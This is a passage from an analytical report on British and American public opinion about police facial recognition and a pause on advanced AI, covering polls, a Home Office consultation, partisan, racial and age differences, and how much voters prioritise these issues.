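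The scenarios also included safeguards. In the police van scenario, the software compares faces with a specific watchlist, and an officer reviews each match before approaching anyone. This description is fair, since British police say they use the software this way, but it may have made the scanning more acceptable. In England and Wales, 88 percent of people could accept live scanning at least sometimes, while 68 percent of Americans told Pew that scanning people on the street was unacceptable. The safeguards help to explain this difference, though Pew's question also had no "sometimes" option.

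In Britain too, acceptance of live facial recognition depended on where and why it was used. The Home Office found that acceptance was higher for airports than for residential streets, and highest for the most serious crimes. Asked to choose benefits from a list, 75 percent said the technology made it easier for police to catch criminals, but only 23 percent said it made them feel safer. Most people apparently see it as a tool for detectives and don't expect it to change their own lives much.

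When respondents chose concerns from another list, 68 percent picked misuse or hacking, 49 percent false identification and 20 percent bias. Londoners seem more worried. In Opinium's poll, two-thirds of them feared that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and half saw a risk of racial bias. The 20 percent probably understates how many people would agree that bias is a risk if asked directly, because people can leave an item on a checklist unticked and still think it is a risk. London may also differ from the rest of the country.

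### Conditional support

Researchers have for years described British support for facial recognition as conditional. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that most people supported the technology when it had a demonstrable public benefit and appropriate safeguards, but that police did not have unconditional support to use it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, later found that 78 percent of people were comfortable with police using it to find missing people and 77 percent with police using it to identify suspects after an incident. According to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, support depends on the software being accurate and unbiased, respecting people's privacy and clearly benefiting society.

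However, "conditional" supporters could include both people who would turn against police facial recognition if the safeguards failed and people who like safeguards, as nearly everyone does, but would keep supporting it without them. In Opinium's national poll, 73 percent supported police use, and 53 percent wanted facial recognition used only where the public clearly benefits and the safeguards are strong. At least 26 percent must have given both answers (73 + 53 − 100), but the figures don't show how many of them would withdraw their support if the safeguards failed.

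The distinction matters in practice because police do not always meet the conditions. The ICO audited five forces and found some good practice, but it also found inconsistent compliance with data protection law and said significant improvements were still needed. Anyone whose support really depends on proper handling of personal data already has some reason to reconsider it, at least for their own force.

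University of Reading surveys provide the strongest sign that public approval of police facial recognition can survive a loss of confidence in how police use it. In 2020, 79 percent of 1,107 people across the UK were comfortable with police using the technology to search for people on watchlists, and 63 percent trusted police to use it responsibly. By January 2026, as Policing Insight also reported, almost 80 percent were still comfortable, but about 55 percent trusted police to use it responsibly. The margin of error for a change between samples of these sizes is about 4 points, so the 8-point fall in trust is probably real, although the later survey left out Scotland and Northern Ireland. At least a quarter of people in 2026 were comfortable with the searches but did not say they trusted police to carry them out responsibly.

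Support for police use of facial recognition rises with trust in the police. The Home Office found that 81 percent of people who completely trusted the police supported it, compared with 30 percent of those who did not trust them at all. Even in the second group, only 39 percent were opposed. Some people who think badly of the police may believe that software would make officers more competent, or fairer than when they rely on memory.

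In Britain, as in America, people support some uses of facial recognition by companies less than they support its use by police. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the public did not trust private companies to use the technology ethically. In 2026 Tarre reported 54 percent support for its use by retailers and 47 percent for its use in schools, but 71 percent for identity checks by banks, which are also private companies. As in the American polls, customers are probably more willing to accept a scan that benefits them, such as a bank's check against fraud.

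Opinium's national and London polls found similar support for police use of facial recognition, at 73 percent and 70 percent, but were reported under very different headlines. The national headline was about "strong support", and the London one was about "mass surveillance" and residents' concerns. Face Int UK benefits from both messages, since it calls itself a "privacy-first" company and would like customers to want facial recognition and be careful about who supplies it. The London poll also found that 72 percent wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used, which is roughly what a government consultation offers.

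### The consultation and who answered it

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) invited views from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. England and Wales had no specific law on police facial recognition, and forces relied on common law, data protection law and human rights law. The government asked which technologies a new law should cover, who should have to follow it, when police should be able to use facial recognition, and what safeguards and oversight they would need. People could object to the technology, but the consultation was about how to regulate police use, on the assumption that it would continue.

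The consultation received 13,845 responses, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Respondents consistently said that police should use facial recognition exceptionally rather than routinely. Many thought police should have to show an operational need and use it only where less intrusive methods would fail. Respondents also frequently raised concerns about privacy, surveillance and civil liberties. These are the government's descriptions of the themes, and words such as "many" and "frequently" do not show whether a majority held a view.

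The consultation had more than three times as many respondents as the Home Office survey, but they chose to take part, so even exact percentages would not represent the public as a whole. Answering took time and some knowledge of the subject, and people with strong feelings are more likely to respond. Campaign groups also encourage their supporters to take part. Liberty, a human rights organisation that wants tight limits on police use, told its readers about the consultation's 17 questions and strongly urged anyone with a view on facial recognition to respond.

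Differences in how motivated people are to respond can reverse the result of a consultation. The survey found 64 supporters and 11 opponents in every 100 people. Suppose that opponents were ten times as likely as supporters to respond (an invented ratio) and that people with no view never did. Opponents would then send 110 responses for every 64 from supporters, or 63 percent of the total. A government that counted those responses like votes would conclude that the public was against facial recognition.

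Both sides nevertheless used the consultation as evidence of what the public thinks. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said the consultation highlighted "strong support" for the technology as well as a need for stronger safeguards. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, said the public had "spoken loud and clear" against a technology that was turning Britain into a surveillance state. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said people "by and large" supported it. She is right about the country, but the evidence for that is the survey, not the consultation. Big Brother Watch may be right about the people who responded to the consultation, and thousands of people can object even when only 11 percent of a large population is opposed.

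A consultation is more useful for collecting arguments, including ones that wouldn't fit in a poll. For example, Gikay's 24-page *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposes general rules in an act of Parliament, with detailed rules in secondary legislation that ministers could update as the technology changed. This proposal is useful for deciding how to write the law, regardless of how many people thought of it.

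Campaigners' written demands can also be more specific than their slogans. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* describes a joint statement in which 12 groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, asked the government to ban live facial recognition except for strictly defined purposes, such as responding to a threat to life or a serious crime, or searching for a missing person or trafficking victim. A judge or an independent administrative body would have to approve each deployment, and police could not use it at protests, polling stations or places of worship. These limits are severe, but they would still allow some of the police uses that were most popular in the surveys.

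### Rules and a regulator, with more cameras

The government had promised to respond within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. Meanwhile, police expanded their use of live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords justice and home affairs committee, asked the Home Secretary why she had allowed fixed cameras as well as mobile ones before Parliament had passed a law. She answered that police already had a legal basis, and that a new framework would help all 43 forces apply the same rules.

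The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, sets out the government's decision to legislate for police and other public bodies and to create an independent regulator that will replace several existing oversight roles. Police will have to show that a deployment is proportionate and based on intelligence, meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. The technology will need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. If a force breaks the rules, the regulator could ask a court to stop it using facial recognition. There will be a statutory code of practice for police and another for private businesses, including shops.

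None of this bans facial recognition, and the Home Office noted that it had already put £11 million into tripling the number of live facial recognition vans available to police. Big Brother Watch wanted the government to halt the expansion until the safeguards were in place, but the government did not agree to such a moratorium on new deployments.

The outcome is closer to the survey's findings than to the consultation responses. Most people in the survey supported police use, and regulation addresses some of their worries about errors and misuse. Respondents to the consultation wanted facial recognition to be exceptional, and tripling the number of vans makes that harder. This doesn't prove that the survey caused the decision, since the Home Office favoured the technology before it sought the public's views. The consultation may have influenced the details of oversight more than whether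 police would keep the cameras.

Immigration enforcement will test what "exceptional" means. Biometric Update reported that the government also plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", and that watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which is a civil rather than a criminal matter. The policing minister had said she would not expect the technology to be used over an unpaid parking fine. The government considers overstaying a visa more serious, but a survey respondent who accepted a police search for "a suspect" may not have been thinking of either.

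In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which only in the code of practice. He also asked how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough money. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it has not yet introduced in Parliament.

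### British support for pausing AI

Britons accept police facial recognition and support a pause on AI, much as Americans do. In Politico's six-country poll of September 2026, 51 percent of British adults chose to pause AI development rather than continue it, compared with 48 percent of Americans.

If this figure and the Home Office's 64 percent described the same population at the same time, at least 15 percent would both support police facial recognition and want to pause AI (64 + 51 − 100). The surveys differ in date and sample, so this minimum is rough. The two views are compatible because police facial recognition is a familiar use of limited software, while developing AI in general could lead to systems that people find harder to imagine or control.

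The similar results across six countries make it less likely that American support for a pause comes mainly from American politics. Britain has few of the companies that a pause would stop, yet about half its adults chose the same answer. The shared wording makes the countries easier to compare, but any bias in the question would affect all six.

### What people learn by discussing it

Many people answer survey questions about technology they have only just heard of. In the Home Office survey, 25 percent had heard a lot or a fair amount about police facial recognition. Thirty-four percent had never heard of officers checking a person's face with a phone, yet 84 percent found it at least sometimes acceptable after reading a short description. At least 18 percent of respondents therefore accepted a police practice they had not heard of before the survey (34 + 84 − 100). King's College London's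 *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* also found large gaps in public knowledge of how little the technology was regulated.

A public dialogue tries to deal with this by giving people evidence and time before asking for their conclusions. The Home Office and Sciencewise, a programme that supports such dialogues, funded one on AI in policing, in which 58 members of the public attended workshops online and in person. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, they heard from experts in AI and policing and considered the opportunities and concerns in depth. Participants saw great potential in AI for policing, which suggests that learning about the technology in detail does not necessarily put people off it.

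The Home Office held another dialogue, specifically on facial recognition, and published the 47-page report alongside its response to the consultation. The Home Office presents the report as separate work with under-represented groups, although Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* described it as the results of the consultation. The Home Office had planned from the start to approach people who might not answer a traditional consultation, so the dialogue was meant to correct one effect of self-selection. Neither the 13,845 consultation responses nor the dialogue group, which was chosen for being under-represented, is a representative sample.

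Discussion without expert evidence is closer to a focus group. The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) reports on three groups held in London in June 2026, with 36 participants in total. Participants were often frustrated with everyday policing but wanted the police to succeed, and most supported greater use of technology, with qualifications. In a survey, a frustrated person and a contented one might both tick "tend to support". Researchers can learn from a conversation that the first hopes cameras will make up for absent officers and the second trusts whoever operates them.

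Scotland held its discussion before its police had adopted live facial recognition, so people could argue about whether to introduce the cameras at all. The later consultation in England and Wales mostly concerned the rules for cameras already in use. The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) describes five focus groups with 26 groups or organisations in April 2025, a public survey at the same time, and a discussion event in May. The organisers of the focus groups chose to listen rather than present the police's case. But representatives of organisations usually arrive with a position, so their views are a poor guide to what an undecided member of the public would think after the same discussion.

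Organisers can find out whether evidence hardens or softens opinion only by asking participants the same questions before and after they hear it. A comparison group that receives no evidence helps to rule out the effect of outside news. Even a carefully designed exercise is limited by small numbers, because a 10-point shift among 58 people is about six people changing their minds. The organisers also choose the experts and the order in which they speak, which can influence a group just as a pollster's wording influences a survey.

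Public dialogue can show which facts people ask for and which conditions they would insist on once they understood the choice. For facial recognition, participants could find out how often a system makes false matches and then decide whether an officer's check is enough protection. Someone can choose "pause" in an online poll about AI without deciding what would count as proof of safety, who would judge it, or what to do if other countries carried on. A group discussing a pause would have to settle these questions.

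## Differences by party, race and age

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the US support restrictions on advanced AI, but Democrats are more willing to prohibit it, and in some polls they are much more likely to say it is developing too fast. On police facial recognition, the parties disagree most about who should regulate it. Racial groups also differ in how they think the police would use it.

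### How bipartisan concern about AI is

In September 2026, Data for Progress found that 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, Common Dreams reported. The AI Policy Institute had found smaller differences in June. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 72 percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. The institute called partisan differences "negligible" in its report.

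A survey of this size cannot measure such small gaps well. It included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error for the 5-point difference on the off switch is about 5 points (1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 362 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 339) ≈ 0.052), and weighting makes it larger. The true gap could be anywhere from zero to 10 points. The off-switch question was also one of the agree/disagree statements that nearly everyone agreed with, which left little room for the parties to differ.

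The detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The report incorrectly gives the widest partisan gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls, which more Republicans than Democrats supported. Its chart of party differences leaves out the question about a ban.

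Two other pollsters found even wider gaps. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel between 16 June and 19 July, and 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

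| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI rather than guardrails | 26% | 18% | 8 |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% | 9 |
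| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No local data centres rather than data centres with guardrails | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

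Sampling error could account for the smaller gaps in the table but not the largest. In a May poll of 1,117 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 5.8 points for Democrats, 5.9 for Republicans and 8.7 for independents. The margin for the difference between the two parties would be about 8 points (√(5.8² + 5.9²) ≈ 8.3). It would still be about 6 points in AP-NORC's April poll of 2,596 adults, based on the published party margins. A 22-point gap is well above both figures.

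Figures for independents need extra caution because pollsters define the group differently. Annenberg announced that 72 percent of independents in its spring survey wanted more regulation, but its later tables show 61 percent for the same survey, apparently because it had changed who it counted as an independent.

### Why Republicans accept safeguards but resist a ban

In the AI Policy Institute's pairings, 9 percent of Republicans chose no regulation over guardrails, but 24 percent chose it over a ban. At least 15 percent of Republicans therefore preferred no regulation only when the alternative was a ban (24 − 9). The equivalent minimum for Democrats is 4 percent (11 − 7).

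Different priorities may explain this. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. An off switch does little harm to growth or to the country's ability to compete with China, whereas a halt to more powerful systems could do a lot of harm to both.

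A pause would also be easier to sustain if other countries joined it, but Republicans are less supportive of international coordination than Democrats. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll from May in which 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

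Fear of China does not seem to turn Republicans against regulation in general. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow China to lead. Forty-eight percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats said limited regulation was the bigger risk.

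*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American AI policymaking between 2017 and 2022, found a similar pattern among politicians. The parties often cooperated at first, but this became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from "soft" measures to stronger ones.

Another probable cause of the Annenberg gap is that asking whether the government has done too little invites people to rate the Trump administration, which Republicans rate more favorably. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI effectively. Yet the parties were about equally worried about AI itself. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life.

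### Whether the president's opposition divides opinion

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If Republican voters follow his cue, their support for slowing down should fall, and Democratic support may rise in reaction.

Two polls on the pace of AI fit that prediction. In a survey from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points, compared with 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Some of YouGov's respondents had no opinion, but the gap was still only 8 points among those who chose "too quickly" or "about the right pace", with 78 percent of Democrats (71 ÷ 91) and 70 percent of Republicans (66 ÷ 94) choosing "too quickly". The Democratic figure is close to AP-NORC's 76 percent, while the Republican figure is 16 points higher than AP-NORC's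 54.

The change may still reflect only differences between the two pollsters' samples and questions. Annenberg, which recruits at random as AP-NORC does, found a 24-point party gap on regulation in February and March, so large party differences existed before September.

Annenberg's surveys are a better test because mostly the same people answered the same question twice. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans and from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats. Both changes could be due to chance, but they give no sign that Republicans were moving towards the president's position. The second survey ended in July, however, before September's public argument over a slowdown.

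Republicans had also disagreed with their leaders over state AI laws. Trump's spending and tax bill originally included a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 50 percent of Republicans opposed the moratorium and 31 percent supported it. Common Sense Media led a coalition against the moratorium, so the poll's wording may have increased the opposition it found. But a year later, only 20 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* likewise found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies.

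Voters may not be following their parties' politicians on AI because those politicians disagree. Politico reported in May 2026 that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. Democrats have not united behind a pause. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on building data centres in three states.

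Many voters don't see AI as either party's issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues tested but still large, and it shows how differently people might answer when a question names the president.

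No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a party leader's position changes support for an AI pause. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the US and the Greens in Germany were more likely than others to favour controls on what AI systems produce. This matches what their parties' leaders say, but the study did not vary what people heard from politicians, and leaders may be following their supporters.

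*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned some respondents to read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others to read about deceptive uses by Republican ones. This design could show how people react when their own side misuses AI, but not when it opposes a pause. The researchers also asked whether governments should immediately stop the development, training and use of powerful AI. In one group of 1,477 respondents, who on average rated Republicans 5.4 out of 7 and Democrats 2.45, 41 percent agreed. That is a lot of support from a mostly Republican-leaning group for a measure that would also take away tools already in use.

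Another randomised study, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and due to finish on 1 November 2026, has participants reflect on different aspects of their identity before giving their views on policy. It does not vary a politician's position either. A direct test would tell only a random half of Republicans that Trump opposes a pause.

The president's opposition could polarise opinion, but the only evidence that it has done so is one comparison between different polls. Opinion on a pause seems more likely to polarise than opinion on safety tests, because Republicans were already less keen on prohibition before the argument in September.

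### Party and facial recognition

On police facial recognition, too, the parties disagree more about regulation than about the technology. In 2021, party was not a major factor in whether people thought widespread police use was a good or bad idea, according to ID Tech Wire. But in the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats said their greater concern was that the government would go too far in regulating it. Sixty-one percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans wanted federal agencies to play a major role in setting standards. Republicans were more inclined to leave the standards to police departments.

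Republicans and Democrats differed more over trust in the police than over the technology itself. VentureBeat's article *Pew* reported that in 2019, 65 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly.

The party gap on the technology in general may have grown since. Morning Consult found Republicans 6 points more likely than Democrats to support it in 2019 and 12 points more likely in 2025. Some of the largest increases in support were among Republicans. If each party made up a third of the roughly 2,000 voters in each survey, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be between 7 and 8 points, so sampling error alone could have produced the 6-point widening.

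Given the timing, Republicans may have warmed to facial recognition because the Trump administration was using it in immigration enforcement. Democrats in Washington had warned that its spread smacked of "creeping authoritarianism", though some conservatives who care about privacy also wanted limits. Familiarity may also explain the shift, since people became used to face scans at airports and on phones in the six years between the two surveys. No poll appears to have tracked either party's views on face scanning by immigration agents.

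Overall support for facial recognition rose by 6 points between 2019 and August 2025, so the enforcement campaign had probably not turned Democrats sharply against it by then. Later events, such as the shooting in Minneapolis in January 2026, could have changed Democrats' views.

### Race

Black adults are more likely than White adults to expect harm from police use of facial recognition. In the 2021 survey, Pew Research Center found that 48 percent of Black adults, 37 percent of Hispanic adults and 18 percent of White adults said police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others. Twenty-eight percent of Black adults and 11 percent of White adults said police would definitely make more false arrests. These figures count only people who answered "definitely", so many more in each group may have thought these outcomes likely.

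Black adults were also less likely to think the technology would make policing fairer: 22 percent did, compared with 40 percent of Hispanic and 36 percent of White adults. In Pew's 2019 survey, 43 percent of Black respondents trusted police to use facial recognition responsibly, 18 points lower than among White respondents.

Despite that distrust, Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) reported that majorities in every racial and ethnic group it compared favoured police using facial recognition to monitor protests. People who expect the police to use a tool unfairly may still want them to have it, perhaps because they also want more protection from crime.

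Race accounts for only a small part of the party gap in trust. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 23 percent of Democrats and 2 percent of Republicans were Black. Given that split, the 18-point difference in trust between Black and White people would produce a party gap of about 4 points (0.21 × 18), compared with the 14 points Pew found. The calculation combines two surveys taken seven years apart, but White Democrats and White Republicans must also have differed in trust.

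Black Americans are, if anything, less wary of advanced AI than White Americans are. Blue Rose Research found that 47 percent of Black respondents were optimistic about its future and 33 percent pessimistic, while White respondents were about evenly divided. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 54 percent of Black voters and 64 percent of White voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, mostly because more Black voters were unsure. Black Americans have reasons to distrust the police in particular, and questions about AI development do not mention the police.

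The same survey found 75 percent support for the ban among Hispanic voters, but it included only 55 of them. The margin of error on that figure is at least 11 points before weighting, so the result does not establish that Hispanic voters support a ban more than White voters do.

### Age

Younger Americans have been more sceptical of police facial recognition than older Americans. In 2021, 42 percent of adults under 30 called widespread police use a bad idea and 35 percent a good one, while 52 percent of people aged 50 and over called it a good idea. Support for facial recognition in general has since risen among young voters, and Morning Consult found in 2025 that their views had moved closer to those of older people.

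Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. AP-NORC found that 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over.

These questions measure different things, so someone who enjoys using AI can be more excited than concerned about it and still think that companies are developing it too fast. Young voters' answers to the AI Policy Institute's policy questions were also mixed. Sixty-four percent of those aged 18 to 34 chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, about the same share as among voters overall. But only 46 percent supported safety tests before release, compared with 83 percent of the oldest group.

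Fox News polls have given conflicting results by age. In December 2025, Balara reported that voters under 30 were more likely to favour slower AI development than those aged 65 and over. Five months later, 69 percent of the younger group and 84 percent of the older one considered regulation urgent. The different questions may not explain the conflict, because YouGov also asked about the pace of AI development and found that more people under 45 (28 percent) than older people (18 percent) thought it was about right.

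The choice of sample may also matter. AP-NORC's result fits Annenberg's summer survey, which also used a random sample and found that 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute's young respondents both vote and volunteer for online surveys, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology.

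Age groups also worry about different things. Annenberg found that 69 percent of people under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50 percent of people aged 65 and over. For harm to the environment, the figures were 67 and 35 percent. Many young people who think AI is moving too fast may therefore be worried about their careers or the electricity data centres use, rather than superintelligence.

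Young people's opinions are also changing quickly. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026, the largest increase in any age group. The view that young people are AI's most enthusiastic supporters may be out of date.

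## How much the public cares, and how often majorities get their way

A majority can want a law and still not care much whether it passes. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how important people consider an issue, and they measure it separately from which side people take. A politician risks little by ignoring a majority that will vote on other issues. In 2026 most Americans wanted tighter control of AI, but they ranked the issue far below the cost of living, and hardly anyone seems to rank facial recognition at all.

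### How Americans rank AI against other issues

AI gets its highest importance ratings when pollsters ask about it alone. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, Balara reported, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent. The question reminded respondents of AI and did not require them to rank it against other issues. Similar shares said the federal government (51 percent) and the tech industry (54 percent) should have a great deal of responsibility for AI.

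An open question is a much harder test, because people have to think of AI themselves. Every month Gallup asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers (Gallup 2026, July questionnaire). Someone who worries about AI but worries more about prices will usually say "prices". The results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no separate row for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", was below half a percent from May to July 2026 and at 1 percent from August to October.

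Questions about voting fall between these two. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October asked which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. The figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three of these five issues, but about two-thirds did not name AI.

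Gallup asked registered voters that month how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. Forty-seven percent called the situation in Iran extremely important, and 30 percent said the same of data-centre construction.

Data centres seem to have brought AI into the campaign more than the technology's dangers did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Some candidates made data centres central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both won.

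But most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters can therefore call an issue a major factor without changing their vote over it. Opposing a data centre is also different from supporting a pause, since a voter may object to the electricity bills and have no view on how powerful the next AI model should be.

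When voters had to pick one top issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters, also found these two issues in the lead. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that most voters named one or the other as the top issue facing the country.

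Senior congressional staff had expected this. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent included inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent included AI or data centres. The staff answered before the summer's news about AI, and they may have underestimated how much data centres would matter to voters. Still, a member of Congress whose advisers did not expect AI to be a top issue had little electoral reason to take on the AI companies.

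| Who answered, and when | What they said about AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered voters, May 2026 | Regulation is extremely or very urgent | 77% |
| Midterm voters, November 2026 | Data centres were a major factor | Over half |
| Adults, October 2026 | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| Registered voters, October 2026 | Data-centre construction is extremely important to their vote | 30% |
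| Senior congressional staff, April 2026 | AI or data centres will be in voters' top three | 6% |
| Adults, August to October 2026 | Computers and technology are the country's most important problem | 1% |

These figures are compatible because the questions measure different degrees of commitment. A voter who calls AI regulation urgent would probably be pleased if Congress passed a law. One who names AI unprompted may already follow the subject and write to a representative about it. But a politician can lose a seat over AI only if voters choose between candidates because of it, and neither the 77 percent nor the 1 percent measures how many voters do.

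### How much people care about facial recognition

No national pollster appears to have included facial recognition in a ranking of issues. In Gallup's open question, objections to police use of it might be counted under police brutality, the nearest category, but that category was at or near zero between April and October 2026. People who object to face scanning might instead mention government power or privacy, but few of them probably consider face scanning the country's biggest problem.

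How much people know about an issue is an indirect clue to how much they care about it. Verasight's *Most Americans don't know what their state spends on facial recognition* reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 52 percent said they were not familiar with their state's current spending on the technology. Twenty percent said the level was about right, 18 percent said it was too high and 11 percent said it was too low. Roughly four in ten of those who gave an opinion were therefore content with the spending.

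The 52 percent overstates indifference, because people can care a great deal about police scanning faces without knowing what their state spends on it. The remaining 48 percent probably includes many people who were guessing, since states rarely publicise a separate figure for facial recognition. But if police use mattered to a large part of the public, more people would probably have a view on whether the state should pay for it.

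Facial recognition is a low priority for its supporters as well as its opponents. Few of the Americans who approve of police use would be likely to vote against a mayor for taking the software away. Decisions can therefore depend on the small number of people who come to council meetings, such as civil liberties campaigners, police chiefs and representatives of companies that sell the software.

### Policing in June 2020

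News can quickly make the public care more about an issue. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests against police violence spread across the United States. In June about one in five Americans named race relations or racism as the country's most important problem. Within days of one another, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Later that month the press reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match.

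In Gallup's yearly question about institutions, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police fell from 53 percent in 2019 to 48 percent in 2020. It is much less clear whether opinion on facial recognition also changed, because no pollster appears to have published answers to the same question from just before and just after the 2020 protests. Morning Consult's polls from June 2019 and August 2025 are too far apart to show whether support for the technology fell in 2020 and then recovered, or rose slowly throughout.

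The protests could affect policy without changing many minds about facial recognition, because people were now watching what the police did. In June 2020, a council member who already disliked the technology had an audience, and companies had a reason to avoid headlines about selling it to the police.

### AI in the summer of 2026

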